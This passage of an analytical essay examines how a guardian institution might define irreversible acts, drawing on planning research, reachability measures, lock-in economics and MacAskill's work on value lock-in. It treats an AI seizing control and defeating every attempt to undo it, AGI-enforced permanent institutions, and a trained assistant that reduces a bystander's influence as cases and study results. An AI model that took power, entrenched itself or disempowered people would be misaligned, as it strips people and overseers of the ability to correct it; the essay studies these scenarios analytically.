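Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions that reach a goal, have studied whether actions can be undone. Early work looked for a single action that would undo another, such as unloading a lorry after loading it. According to *On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings* (2011), a solvable problem in which every action has an inverse contains no deadlocks, which are states from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal.

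In *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (2020), Morak, Chrpa and colleagues proposed a broader notion. An action is reversible relative to a set of states if, for each state in the set where someone can take it, some sequence of further actions leads back to that state. It is *uniformly* reversible if the same sequence, called a reverse plan, works for all of them. A reverse plan is more useful to a guardian than an assurance that some way back exists, because the applicant could file it with the application.

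But a single recipe seldom works everywhere. If the recipe for undoing a highway always replants oaks, it restores an oak forest but turns a beech forest into an oak one. Planning researchers have proved that one recipe works in every possible state only if none of its steps involves anything that the original action's conditions left unspecified. A licence to fell "forest" could therefore never count as uniformly reversible, but a licence to fell a particular arrangement of oaks might, if the recipe restored exactly that arrangement.

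Checking whether there is a way back can also be very hard. In the 2020 paper, checking for reversibility is at least as hard as planning itself, which can already be too hard for computers on large problems. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026) shows that in the most general case the question is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer it correctly every time. If the list of objects is fixed, a procedure exists, though the memory it needs can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. People would go on inventing things during a long reflection, so its guardian could not fix the list. Honest judges may therefore be unable to say whether a move is returnable or one-way, even when the definition is precise.

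### The vase that weighs as much as the galaxy

Adding one fact to the description changed the treaty example, and a similar addition shows how little the relative reachability score measures importance. If each state in the original four-state world also records whether a vase is intact, there are eight states. Breaking the vase puts four of them out of reach, and so does sending the probes, so both acts score 0.5.

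If a feature can change in only one direction, independently of everything else, losing its original value halves the number of reachable states. Breaking one vase out of many therefore scores 0.5, breaking two scores 0.75, and breaking ten scores 0.999. The score ranks these acts correctly but makes ten broken vases less than twice as bad as one.

*Learning the Arrow of Time* (Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) proposes a measure that does grow in proportion to the damage. It fits a number to each state that tends to rise over time as a program acts at random. Random actions break vases and don't mend them, so states with more broken vases get higher numbers, and breaking a hundred scores about a hundred times as much as breaking one. This measure also depends on the description. A pendulum slowed by friction shows a direction in time only because the description leaves out the microscopic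 processes behind the friction.

None of these measures counts a galaxy as more important than a vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback, because people care far more about reaching some states than others. That would correct the problem, but the weights would reflect the values of whoever gave the feedback.

A legislature could fix the description before the guardian starts work, by listing features such as living lineages, the power to dismiss a government and whether anything self-replicating has left the solar system. The guardian could then no longer add a detail to the description to justify vetoing an application it disliked. But like any mandate written in advance, the list would reflect its drafters' judgement of what matters and would go out of date. A list written in 1800, for example, would not have mentioned space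 probes or genomes.

### When return is only likely

Few real actions have certain outcomes. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that a recall signal would bring the probes home, and that nothing else will work if it fails. From C, the best chance of reaching A or B is then 0.3, and sending the probes scores (0.7 + 0.7)/4 = 0.35. Suppose also that a government which leaves the treaty has a 0.02 chance of never getting back in. Leaving the treaty then scores (0.02 + 0.02)/4 = 0.01 instead of 0. A guardian that blocks every action with a loss above zero would block both.

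Setting a threshold is easy in this small world because any value between 0.01 and 0.35 gives the same verdicts. If many acts had scores spread across that range, the choice of threshold would be a matter of convention.

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) wanted a robot to explore without getting stuck or breaking, like a novice pilot who keeps a model helicopter low enough to land safely. Requiring a guaranteed return was too strict for most environments, since some unlucky sequence of events can nearly always wreck the robot. They therefore call a policy δ-safe if, whenever somebody stops the exploration, the robot can get home with probability at least δ, which the user chooses.

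They also show that safety is a property of whole policies rather than single steps. In one of their examples, the same first move begins one plan that is safe at a level of 0.8 and another that is certain to end in a trap. A guardian that judges each act separately will miss this. An experiment with a 1 per cent chance of permanently poisoning a lake passes a test at δ = 0.95, but a hundred such experiments, each of which passes, together have a 63 per cent chance of poisoning it.

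A way back may also exist without anyone knowing which it is. In another example, the robot has two equally likely maps, and a different route leads home on each. There is a way home whichever map is right, but a robot that has to commit to one route may choose the wrong one. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a single return policy that works well enough across everything the robot believes possible. If a damaged island has two possible remedies and the wrong one would destroy it, their rule puts the chance of return at about a half, even though a cure certainly exists.

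For a similar reason, judges can't average their beliefs into one map. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that biologists can revive the frog from frozen tissue, and the first attempt will work if they can. On an averaged map, each attempt succeeds half the time, so at least one of ten attempts succeeds with probability 0.999. The true probability is still 0.5, because if the first attempt fails, so will all the others. Moldovan and Abbeel add that deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case. Their algorithm uses a stricter test that is practical to compute, so it may reject safe plans.

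Planning researchers have tried to define reversibility without probabilities. In *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (2024), Med, Chrpa and colleagues call an action weakly reversible if an attempt to undo it might succeed, and strongly reversible if some policy guarantees success, assuming that every possible outcome of a repeated action eventually occurs. This restores a yes-or-no classification, but Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo found in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) that even a guaranteed way back may have no upper limit on its cost.

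Suppose a country can rejoin the treaty only through a conference, which fails half the time and can then be repeated. The country is sure to get back in eventually, so leaving is strongly reversible, but no fixed number of conferences guarantees its return. The probability that it rejoins within five is 31/32, or about 0.97. Canonaco and colleagues therefore call an action reversible within a budget *k* only if undoing it takes no more than *k* even in the worst case. Their rule is useful for deciding when a software agent should ask a person before it acts, but applying it to a guardian means that somebody must again choose the undo cost.

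Most writers on reachability also discount for time. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and one a hundred steps away has 0.37. If a step is a year, the forest with its 400-year-old trees has a reachability of 0.02 after the highway is built, compared with 1 without discounting. A judge who wants to keep a sharp line between reversible and irreversible must therefore count a 400-year wait as no loss.

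### One policy for a divided humanity

Reachability definitions assume the best possible policy, as if a single agent chose every action, but humanity does not act as a single agent. Suppose a weapon design is published, 5,000 people copy it, and all of them sincerely agree to delete it. If each person independently follows through with probability 0.999, the chance that no copy survives is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.007. A model that treats humanity as one agent would include "everyone deletes the file" as a single action, and publication would count as fully reversible.

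One alternative is to draw the map for a smaller party and treat everyone else as part of the environment. The government that wants the design back would then have at best a chance close to 0.007 of recovering it. But different parties would have different maps, so the mandate would have to specify whose map counts.

Another option is to judge whether there is a way back under some standard policy instead of the best one. Rahaman and colleagues use random behaviour as the standard, to avoid depending on one person's skills. They give the example of *kintsugi*, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery, where someone who had only watched a master at work would conclude that pots tend to mend themselves. But random behaviour would be far too harsh a standard for a guardian, because people acting at random would never rebuild a bridge, and almost everything worth doing would count as irreversible.

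Even if a state remains reachable, it matters who can reach it. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that attainable utility and the future-task method protect the agent's own options. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured how an assistant can affect other people's options. They built grid rooms with a user, a bystander and an assistant that helps only the user, and compared how much the bystander's choices affected the future with a trained assistant and with a reference one. The trained assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 27 to 96 per cent of the rooms, depending on the conditions. Yang and colleagues argue that measures based on reachability can miss this loss because other agents may still be able to bring about the same states.

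Their measure, empowerment, is the amount of information that a person's actions carry about what happens next. A citizen who is equally likely to press either of two buttons has one bit of influence if the buttons lead to different futures, and none if they lead to the same one. After the handover to an AI, a map that counts the AI's own actions may show every earlier arrangement as reachable even though no citizen can bring any of them about. A guardian could use empowerment as its test, but Turner and colleagues object that the measure depends on how one encodes the actions, so the description problem would move from states to actions.

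### The eight cases on the map

The verdicts below assume no discount for time and a description that includes whatever each act changes. In the middle column, one policy controls all human action but not the AI that takes power. The last column covers only what a party that wants the act undone could do while everyone else behaves as usual.

| Test case | Humanity acting as one | One party acting alone |
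|---|---|---|
| Interstellar probes | Irreversible, unless the map includes faster engines that nobody has yet built | Irreversible |
| Radio message | Irreversible | Irreversible |
| Handing control to an AI | Irreversible, because the AI defeats every attempt | Irreversible |
| Weapon design | Reversible, if the description leaves out what people remember | Irreversible in practice, since some copy survives |
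| Species dying out | Irreversible for the lineage, uncertain for the traits | The same |
| Highway through a forest | Reversible after four centuries | Uncertain, because later governments may stop the regrowth |
| Unamendable clause | Reversible | Depends on whether the party has the power to repeal it |
| Altered motivation | Reversible | Perhaps no such party exists |

The reachability test classifies both of Ord's examples as irreversible on the day of the decision, without requiring an estimate of whether a settled galaxy or a ruling AI would be good. Neither the physical test nor the option-value test gives this result. Judges who share a map will also agree on most of the middle column.

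Whether the definition leaves ordinary life alone depends entirely on how states are described. If the states record each person's lunch, eating a sandwich is irreversible, and the guardian may block it. A less detailed description would exempt the sandwich, but it could also leave out the frog or the old forest, and reachability alone doesn't determine how much detail to omit.

The map also shows a way back from the unamendable clause and from the altered motives. In both cases a majority may never want to take it, but a definition based only on whether a route exists will still class the act as reversible.

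## Social definitions: arrangements that nobody will or can change

Being able to undo an act makes no difference to how anyone lives if nobody ever undoes it. Social definitions therefore count an act as irreversible if it could be undone but the people who would have to undo it are unwilling, can't coordinate, or are stopped by someone else.

Social definitions change the party more than any of the other four settings. Reachability definitions assume that humanity follows the best possible policy, but here the party is a real population with its habits, quarrels and police. This is close to Pols and Romijn's view that a change is irreversible *for someone*. π is now the probability that this population *will* restore the feature, whereas earlier definitions measured whether it *could*.

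### Why people don't go back

Economists have studied irreversibility in three separate literatures. The first, on option value, concerns the opportunities people give up when they make an investment they can't take back. The second, on hysteresis, concerns systems that can settle into more than one stable condition. Suppose commuters abandon a railway when the fare rises above 10, the operator then runs fewer trains, and passengers return only when the fare falls below 6. At a fare of 8, the line may be busy or empty depending on its history. The third, on lock-in, grew out of the theory of complex systems and concerns cases where each person's choice makes the same choice more attractive to the next person.

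*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), by the economist W. Brian Arthur, gives the best-known model of lock-in. Newcomers arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B, each of which improves as more people adopt it. Each newcomer is equally likely to naturally prefer A or B. Suppose that preference is worth 10, and every earlier adopter adds 1 to a technology's value. At first, people follow their own taste. But if chance gives B a lead of 11, the next person who prefers A gets more from B and chooses it. From then on, every newcomer chooses B regardless of taste. With these figures, one technology gains such a lead after 121 newcomers on average.

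A lead of 11 is a natural break, because the market can go either way before that point and only one way afterwards. The undo cost, by contrast, grows gradually with the lead. At a lead of 11, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 per buyer would bring the people who prefer A back to it, and at a lead of 500 the subsidy would have to exceed 490. A guardian would also find the break hard to predict. Knowledge of supply and demand is not enough to predict the final market shares, according to Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983).

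Railway track gauges show how hard it can be to go back. *Path dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on the economic history site EH.net, notes that a gauge is more useful to a railway when more of its connecting lines use it. A company that converts alone cuts itself off from its neighbours, so the companies must convert together.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who doubt that harmful lock-in is common, distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the mildest, early events decide the outcome but leave nobody worse off. In the next, people regret the outcome, but only because they have since learned something they couldn't have known at the time. In the most serious, people ended up with a worse outcome even though they could have known that a better choice was available. Economists object mainly to the most serious degree, but the long reflection exists largely because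 of regrets that only hindsight reveals. Nobody can identify such regrets in advance, so a guardian can at most estimate how hard people would find it to reverse an act if they came to regret it.

Groups that profit from an arrangement can also keep it in place. If a subsidy costs each of ten million taxpayers 1 a year and pays each of 100 farms 100,000, a farm can gain by spending tens of thousands on lobbying to keep it, but no taxpayer gains by spending more than 1 a year to oppose it. The subsidy may therefore survive even if most voters dislike it.

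Rules against amendment can block a change that a large majority wants. People can also lose the knowledge they need to go back. A country that closes its last shipyard may keep the drawings and still be unable to build a ship once everyone who knew how has retired. People may also lose the wish to go back, as in the eighth test case. Rulers can prevent a return by force, using soldiers and police or, perhaps one day, machines. The forecast depends on the cause. Railways can replace a bad gauge by agreeing on a date to convert, but agreement among citizens doesn't help if the army won't let them act on it.

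### Value lock-in

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* applies the idea of lock-in to values. According to *What is lock in*, a survey of definitions on LessWrong, he means that one ideology or value system, or one set of them, takes control of a region or the world and persists for an extremely long time. He compares society to molten glass, which people can blow into many shapes until it cools. His example is China, where rival schools of philosophy competed during the Hundred Schools of Thought. By the Song dynasty, more than a thousand years later, the dominant ideas had become much harder to change. He thinks the world is now in a period like the Hundred Schools, and that AI could end it.

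Eric Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects that MacAskill never offers a way to measure how malleable a society is. Without one, a guardian can't tell whether a society is becoming harder to change. Schliesser adds that historians also call the age of the Hundred Schools the Warring States period, and suggests that the absence of an empire helped keep its ideas diverse. In his view, MacAskill treats technology as the cause of lock-in and neglects the institutions that keep many views alive. If Schliesser is right, a guardian worried about lock-in should watch conquests and mergers of states at least as closely as inventions.

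*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives a more exact definition. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) A feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. Suppose ten ideologies each have a 10 per cent chance of prevailing. A war that raises one of them to 90 per cent clearly causes lock-in. If the war raises it only to 40 per cent, whether that counts as lock-in depends on what "much less" means.

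MacAskill adopts this definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) and accepts that it provides no bright line. He prefers it to a definition based on the impossibility of leaving a state, because that would omit rulers who keep shaping a society indefinitely and could change their minds at any time, but won't. He regards this as one of the central cases. *What is lock in* also quotes a broader definition, which covers any property of the world that will very probably hold for a very long time and so would include the saltiness of the sea. Riedel's own earlier version is much narrower and requires a single decision-making authority, run by an AGI with stable values. It would not apply to a population with altered motives if no single authority ruled it.

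### How long an arrangement lasts

The social definition concerns what people will do, so a natural measure is an arrangement's chance of surviving. If people have the same chance *h* of reversing it each year, it lasts *n* years with probability (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of reversal | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years | Even odds of ending within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
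| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically never | 69 years |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 693 years |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 6,931 years |

This scale has no natural cut-off. If the guardian may block anything with at least a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century, it can block an arrangement with a 0.10 per cent yearly chance of reversal but must allow one with a 0.11 per cent yearly chance, which has an 89.6 per cent chance of lasting that long. Any other cut-off would also separate nearly identical arrangements.

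Judges would also struggle to estimate the rates. A constitution with a 1 per cent chance of ending each year has only an 8 per cent chance of lasting 250 years, so surviving that long is good evidence that the true rate is lower. But the chance of lasting 250 years is 78 per cent at a yearly rate of 0.1 per cent and 98 per cent at 0.01 per cent, so the record hardly helps a judge choose between these two rates. The choice matters because the higher rate implies even odds of ending within about 700 years, and the lower rate within about 7,000.

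### Can AI hold an institution's goals fixed?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could make an institution last far longer than anything in this table. MacAskill summarises their argument in Forethought's essay and adds reasons to expect little disruption from outside or within. Together, the steps are:

1. Somebody can write down an institution's goals, for instance as a constitution, and build an AGI that understands them and aims to enforce them.
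2. The AGI can get the power to do so, either by running the country or because all military and police machines obey the constitution and stop anyone from building machines that don't.
3. Software doesn't age, and copies stored in several places protect the AGI from accidents.
4. Its goals don't drift, because its keepers can reload the original version to check the later ones.
5. No outside power overthrows the institution, because one power dominates the world or because defence has become much easier than attack.
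6. No surprise overthrows it from within, because there are few new inventions left to make and good forecasting prevents blunders.

Therefore the institution could pursue its goals for millions of years, and in the estimate of *AGI and Lock-in* perhaps for trillions.

Robin Hanson, reviewing MacAskill's book in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), disputes that immortality leads to stable values. Firms, clubs and nations can live indefinitely, and their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't die either, but its values often change and it "consistently rots". The fourth step is a reply to this objection, because no firm can bring back its founders unchanged and ask them whether it has strayed. MacAskill compares this to a country conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret its constitution. Reloading the original could reveal that the goals had changed, but the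 original might know no better than anyone else how they apply to a situation that nobody foresaw when building it.

Copies protect the system from accidents much better than from sabotage. Suppose five sites each have an independent 1 per cent chance of destruction in a year, and engineers rebuild any lost site before the next year begins. The chance of losing all five in the same year is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. If there is also a 0.01 per cent yearly chance that an insider corrupts every copy at once, that risk is a million times larger. The institution then has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years and almost no chance of lasting millions.

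Schliesser considers the fifth step utopian because *AGI and Lock-in* imagines most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set up such an institution while under the strain of climate change. MacAskill's version depends less on agreement. He thinks that rapid AI progress could turn one country's small lead into dominance, or that a single country could lock in its own constitution and hold on to a share of world power. Hanson doubts that any power would pull ahead so suddenly, and adds that even a dominant one would meet competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. That is too far off to matter for a guardian whose task might last 10,000 years.

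The argument also depends on somebody wanting such an institution. People have a reason to want one, since staying in power helps them promote whatever they value, and history supports MacAskill on this point. He cites Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars, and Catharism had vanished from Europe by 1350.

### Would a self-enforcing regime create a gap?

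At present, people reverse social arrangements because rulers die, children disagree with their parents, neighbours invade and inventions upset the economy. If machines removed all these causes at once, the yearly chance of reversal might drop from around 1 per cent to something like one in a million, with no arrangement at a rate in between. A regime with a one-in-a-million rate has a 99 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years. Any threshold between the two rates would classify every arrangement the same way, so the guardian would have its natural break.

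The gap would exist only if nobody built anything to fill it. MacAskill expects that countries may want temporary treaties enforced by AGI. Designers could also let a three-quarters majority overrule the AGI, put it in charge of the police but not the army, or have its authority expire after fifty years. An applicant who wanted to get past the guardian would have a strong reason to design a regime just on the permitted side of the line.

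A regime might also cross the gap gradually, by what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity. Leaders who will very probably hold power for 10 years use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. If each stage carries a 10 per cent risk of collapse, the regime has a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten stages, or 10,230 years, and its chance of survival falls towards zero as the stages continue. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves at every stage, the chance of survival never falls below about 81 per cent.

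This difference between a chance that sinks to zero and one that levels off is a difference in kind, and nobody has to choose a horizon to find it. But the two regimes carry the same risk in the first ten years, so a judge would have to forecast all the later stages to tell them apart. The level at which the chance settles also varies continuously, so the guardian would still have to decide what level is too high. The chance settles at about 29 per cent if the risk starts at 50 per cent and halves at each stage, and at 98 per cent if the risk starts at 1 per cent.

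### The clause that nobody may amend

Several countries have put unamendable provisions in their constitutions. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 forbids any amendment affecting its principle of human dignity, although its last article allows the German people to replace the whole text. The Honduran constitution of 1982 is the closest match to the seventh test case. It barred former presidents from serving again and forbade amending either the bar or the article that protected it. The Supreme Court set the bar aside in 2015, and the sitting president was declared the winner of a disputed election in 2017.

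The Honduran clause lasted 33 years. One case can't establish a rate of reversal, but it illustrates that such a clause binds only while courts, soldiers and voters treat it as binding. Suppose a clause that nobody defends has a 2 per cent chance of reversal each year, and the same clause backed by a loyal court and army has a 0.2 per cent chance. Their chances of lasting a century are then 13 and 82 per cent. If an incorruptible machine enforced the clause and the yearly chance of reversal were one in a million, its chance of lasting a century would be 99.99 per cent. The text is the same in all three cases, so a guardian can't tell from the text alone whether the arrangement is irreversible.

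A sensible guardian might therefore let parliament pass the clause and veto only the machine, a version of the handover in the third test case. But an early act can turn out to be decisive. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may have achieved a lasting lock-in. If the United States reaches superintelligence first, and machines then enforce institutions based on liberal ideas, the constitution of 1787 will have steered the very long-term future. No guardian in 1787 could have foreseen this, and a rule of vetoing any constitution with a small chance of such an effect would have blocked every constitution.

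### Motives that nobody wants back

The eighth test case needs no enforcement because nobody wants to go back. MacAskill describes individuals who might do something similar to themselves, such as a zealot who chooses a faith that no evidence can shake, or a party loyalist who chooses an unconditional preference for the party. Some new preferences would be self-preserving, like a wish to obey a certain teacher and to keep wanting to obey. Rulers who could design their citizens' preferences wouldn't need to watch or threaten them, because the citizens would sincerely support the regime.

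The altered motives are irreversible under a social definition, but not under the option-value and reachability tests. If the yearly chance that people will choose to care about status again is 0.01 per cent, the change has a 99 per cent chance of lasting a century. But any deep change of mind is about as unlikely to be reversed. Few people who have stopped believing in witches, for example, want the belief back. A judge who looks only at persistence must therefore treat a successful argument the same as a drug with the same effect.

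One way to separate them is to check whether people consented beforehand. This test protects people from a programme imposed on them, but it judges the change by the values they held before it. For example, it would count against a treatment that made slave owners abolitionists, because they would have refused it.

A judge could instead find out whether people can still be argued out of their new outlook. Someone who has changed their mind for reasons can usually change it again for better ones, while MacAskill's zealot cannot. Psychologists could test this by presenting the old arguments to people who have had the treatment. But if those people are unmoved by the case for ambition, the treatment may have damaged their judgement, or the case itself may be weak. The judge would have to assess the argument to know which.

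Counting the people who keep the old motives would be less controversial, because two judges who disagree about the worth of status can agree on the number. The test case is extreme because the programme reaches everyone. If 1 per cent of eight billion people stay out, 80 million people can still want what the others have given up, describe it to them and raise children who want it too. Counting works less well if the minority has no influence, and MacAskill worries most about self-modification by people who will hold power for an extremely long time.

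It also fails when no single act affects everyone. MacAskill cites Max Planck's view that science advances mainly as older generations die and newer ones with better views replace them. He suggests that moral progress may depend on the same process, which would stop if parents could choose their children's values. Millions of parents, each choosing separately, could then lock in the moral views of their time, and the guardian could prevent this only by supervising how people have children.

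### A veto over ordinary politics

Most laws, religions and technologies entrench something. People plan their retirement around a pension scheme, and a new school system trains teachers who will defend it. Suppose a country is about to give women the vote, with a 0.05 per cent chance each year of later taking it away. The reform then has a 95 per cent chance of lasting a century, so a guardian with a 90 per cent threshold could block it. Under the definition of lock-in based on uncertainty, a guardian could also block the abolition of slavery, since lasting abolition greatly reduces doubt about whether slavery will exist in the long run.

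The veto would also favour existing arrangements. Before women had the vote, their exclusion was entrenched too, in law and in the habits of the men who could have changed it. But a guardian with only a veto can't block the keeping of an old law, because that isn't an act. Parties that benefit from current arrangements could ask the guardian to block a reform on the grounds that it would last, and their case would be stronger if the reform were popular.

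Such a mandate might extend to the ways MacAskill says cultures entrench themselves, which include immigration, population growth and success in new environments as well as conquest. He also suggests international rules to keep any single country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one company from dominating a market. A guardian with the same concerns could claim a say over migration and birth rates. Hanson suspects that many people who want to regulate competition between values really want to lock in today's values, though he exempts MacAskill. Hanson also guesses that values would converge much faster under central regulation than through competition.

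The argument for the social definition is that a guardian without it can't block some of the acts that matter most. The strict physical test allows the handover to an AI, and the test for a way back allows the altered motives. MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of something other than human extinction or an AI taking power from humanity. The other causes he has in mind are largely social, such as concentrated power, enforced institutions and the design of new beings. The estimate is his own judgement, but if it is even roughly right, a guardian that ignored social irreversibility would miss most of what it was created to prevent. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill warned that locking in today's best guesses could permanently entrench errors that nobody can yet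 see. That risk applies to popular arrangements as well as to tyrannies.

A narrower rule would keep much of this protection. The guardian could block an arrangement only if it leaves nobody living under it with a working means of changing it, or removes everyone's wish to change it. Pension schemes, churches, railway gauges and votes for women would be exempt, since people can vote, leave or convert. The guardian could still block a machine that enforces a constitution with no override, or a worldwide alteration of motives. But this rule would allow MacAskill's central case, a dictatorship whose ruler could reform it at any time but never will. It would also allow the early stages of a regime that is on its way to escape velocity.

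### The eight cases

The verdicts below use the broad definition, with the threshold set at a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century. They are forecasts, and judges could reasonably dispute several of them.

| Test case | Verdict | What keeps people from going back |
|---|---|---|
| Interstellar probes | Irreversible | Whoever arrives first may be able to hold a star system against all rivals |
| Radio message | Outside the definition | Physics, since no way back exists |
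| Handing control to an AI | Irreversible | The AI prevents it |
| Weapon design | Irreversible | Thousands of holders would all have to delete their copies |
| Species dying out | Outside the definition for the lineage, uncertain for the traits | Nobody may be willing to pay for a revival |
| Highway through a forest | Probably irreversible | Drivers and businesses come to depend on the road |
| Unamendable clause | Depends on who enforces it | Courts, soldiers or machines |
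| Altered motivation | Irreversible | Nobody wants to |

The entry for the probes depends on a possibility MacAskill raises, that settled star systems will be much easier to defend than to attack. If so, the first division of them could last indefinitely, whether it came from a race, an auction or a treaty. The highway now falls in the same class as the probes because commuters and petrol station owners would resist its removal, not because the trees are old. A guardian using the broad definition could therefore block a road through a car park for the same reason.

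The broad definition also applies to the guardian itself. This is an example of what MacAskill calls the lock-in paradox, in which people must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. To have a 90 per cent chance of surviving a 10,000-year reflection, the guardian would need a yearly chance of abolition of about one in 95,000, lower than that of any arrangement in the survival table. Under the broad definition, it would have to veto a parliament's proposal to create a second guardian of this kind.

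## Irreversible losses caused by a refusal

All the definitions so far cover only the proposed act. But a guardian's refusal can also cause irreversible losses. If the guardian blocks a drug for five years, patients whom the drug would have saved die in the meantime. A guardian whose mandate covers only the proposed act never has to consider those deaths.

Sunstein thinks that in environmental policy any choice may cause irreversible losses. Some greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries, so the effects of burning fossil fuels are irreversible for practical purposes. But giving up fossil fuels may push countries towards nuclear power, which has its own irreversible dangers, and the money spent on either can't be recovered. The American judge Richard Posner therefore sees emission cuts now as paying to keep an option open, while others argue from the same uncertainty that governments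 should invest less because of these sunk costs. Sunstein sides with Posner, but only after asking how likely and how large the losses are on each side.

Suppose a government asks a guardian for permission to replace its coal plants with nuclear ones. The guardian refuses because the nuclear waste will last for thousands of years. The existing coal plants need no permission, so they keep emitting greenhouse gases.

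### Three galaxies a year

The largest losses from delay concern the settlement of space. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, a light signal sent from Earth today can reach only galaxies now within about 16.5 billion light years. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, counts roughly 20 billion galaxies in that region. Its edge moves inward by about one light year every year, putting about three more galaxies permanently out of reach. Both Ord and the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) put the edge at a redshift of about 1.8 (redshift measures how far expansion has stretched a galaxy's light). Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a famous photograph of the distant universe, are already beyond it.

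If a guardian vetoes the launch of the probes, no possible agent can recover the galaxies lost through the delay. Their loss therefore meets even the strict physical test of irreversibility, which the launch does not meet on the day it happens. A guardian that also applied the test to its own refusals would have to allow the launch.

The table sets Ord's figures, rounded, against some proposed lengths for the long reflection.

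| Length of delay | Galaxies lost | Share of those within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 500 years | 1,500 | 1 in 10 million |
| 10,000 years | 30,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 million years | 3 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 billion years | 3 to 4 billion | About 20% |

Ord thinks the last column is the one that matters. In *The Precipice* (2020) he rejects a "grand strategy of haste" because each year of delay loses only about one part in five billion of the galaxies we could reach. If a year of reflection raises the chance of a good future by one in five billion, the expected gain is a five-billionth of 20 billion galaxies, or four, which is more than the three lost by waiting.

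Delay can even enlarge the region humanity can reach if the time is used to develop faster craft. The region's volume grows with the cube of a craft's speed, so raising the top speed from 50 to 51 per cent of the speed of light adds about 6 per cent, enough to make up for some 300 million years of waiting. The guardian would prevent this gain if it also blocked research on engines. Ord's figures depend on the assumption that the dark energy behind the expansion stays constant. If it doesn't, delay might put no galaxy permanently out of reach, or humanity might have much less time than he estimates.

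Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, counts a different loss, the energy that stars radiate into empty space while nobody lives near them. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, has 10¹³ stars and that each could support 10 billion people. The supercluster could then support 10²³ people at a time, so more than 10¹³ potential lives are lost with every second of delay. Yet he concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting the risk of losing everything by one percentage point is worth a delay of at least that long.

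A reader commenting on *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* argues that Bostrom's reasoning supports waiting millennia before building a superintelligence, because one built with today's values could itself be an existential catastrophe by the standards of wiser people. But waiting doesn't always make people safer. Another commenter suggests that most of the dangers may be local, in which case keeping everyone in one place increases the risk. Ord likewise expects a civilisation spread over many stars to survive disasters better. If staying in one solar system added a one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year, the expected loss would be 5,000 times the yearly loss from galaxies receding out of reach. Extinction could therefore be the gravest irreversible loss caused by refusing to let people settle elsewhere.

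### People who die waiting

Bostrom's figures include everyone who might ever live. He also considers a person-affecting view, on which people's duties are mainly to those who exist now or will come to exist. Under that view, people who never exist because settlement was delayed have lost nothing, and extinction is bad because it shortens the lives of those alive, by about 40 years each in his rough estimate.

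If only people now alive count, a refusal is much harder to justify. A guardian might block a treatment for ageing because people who had stopped ageing would never agree to start again. If the treatment would have given 20 more years to 100,000 people a year, each year of refusal loses 2 million years of life. Extinction would take 40 years from each of eight billion people, or 320 billion years in total. The refusal is therefore worthwhile only if each year of it cuts the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 160,000. Someone who counts all possible lives, and considers only the galaxies lost through delay, would accept a cut of 1 in 5 billion. Bostrom adds that speed matters even more if some people now alive might live long enough to enjoy a settled universe.

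Such a ban would also be hard to maintain. One commenter in the same thread can't imagine governments paying for Alzheimer's research while forbidding anything that extends life past 120, but thinks governments could delay a technology that is expensive and has no obvious benefit for the individual. A guardian might hold back the probes for centuries but lose its power the first time it refused a cure.

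### What Hanson and Stocker object to

In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, Hanson considers the combined effect of many refusals. Small choices by many people tend to move in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that people could reverse only with enormous difficulty. An authority that prevented all such change for centuries would need much more control than one that prevented only nuclear wars and pandemics. Hanson expects that people under that control would get used to a static world and come to think it ideal. If ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

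If he is right, a long series of refusals would have the same result as the programme in the eighth test case, because it would change what people want until nobody wished to go back. A guardian might also block its own abolition, arguing that somebody would launch the probes the next day. The drafters could exempt abolition from the veto, or let the mandate expire unless a fresh vote renews it, but either would let an impatient majority end the reflection early.

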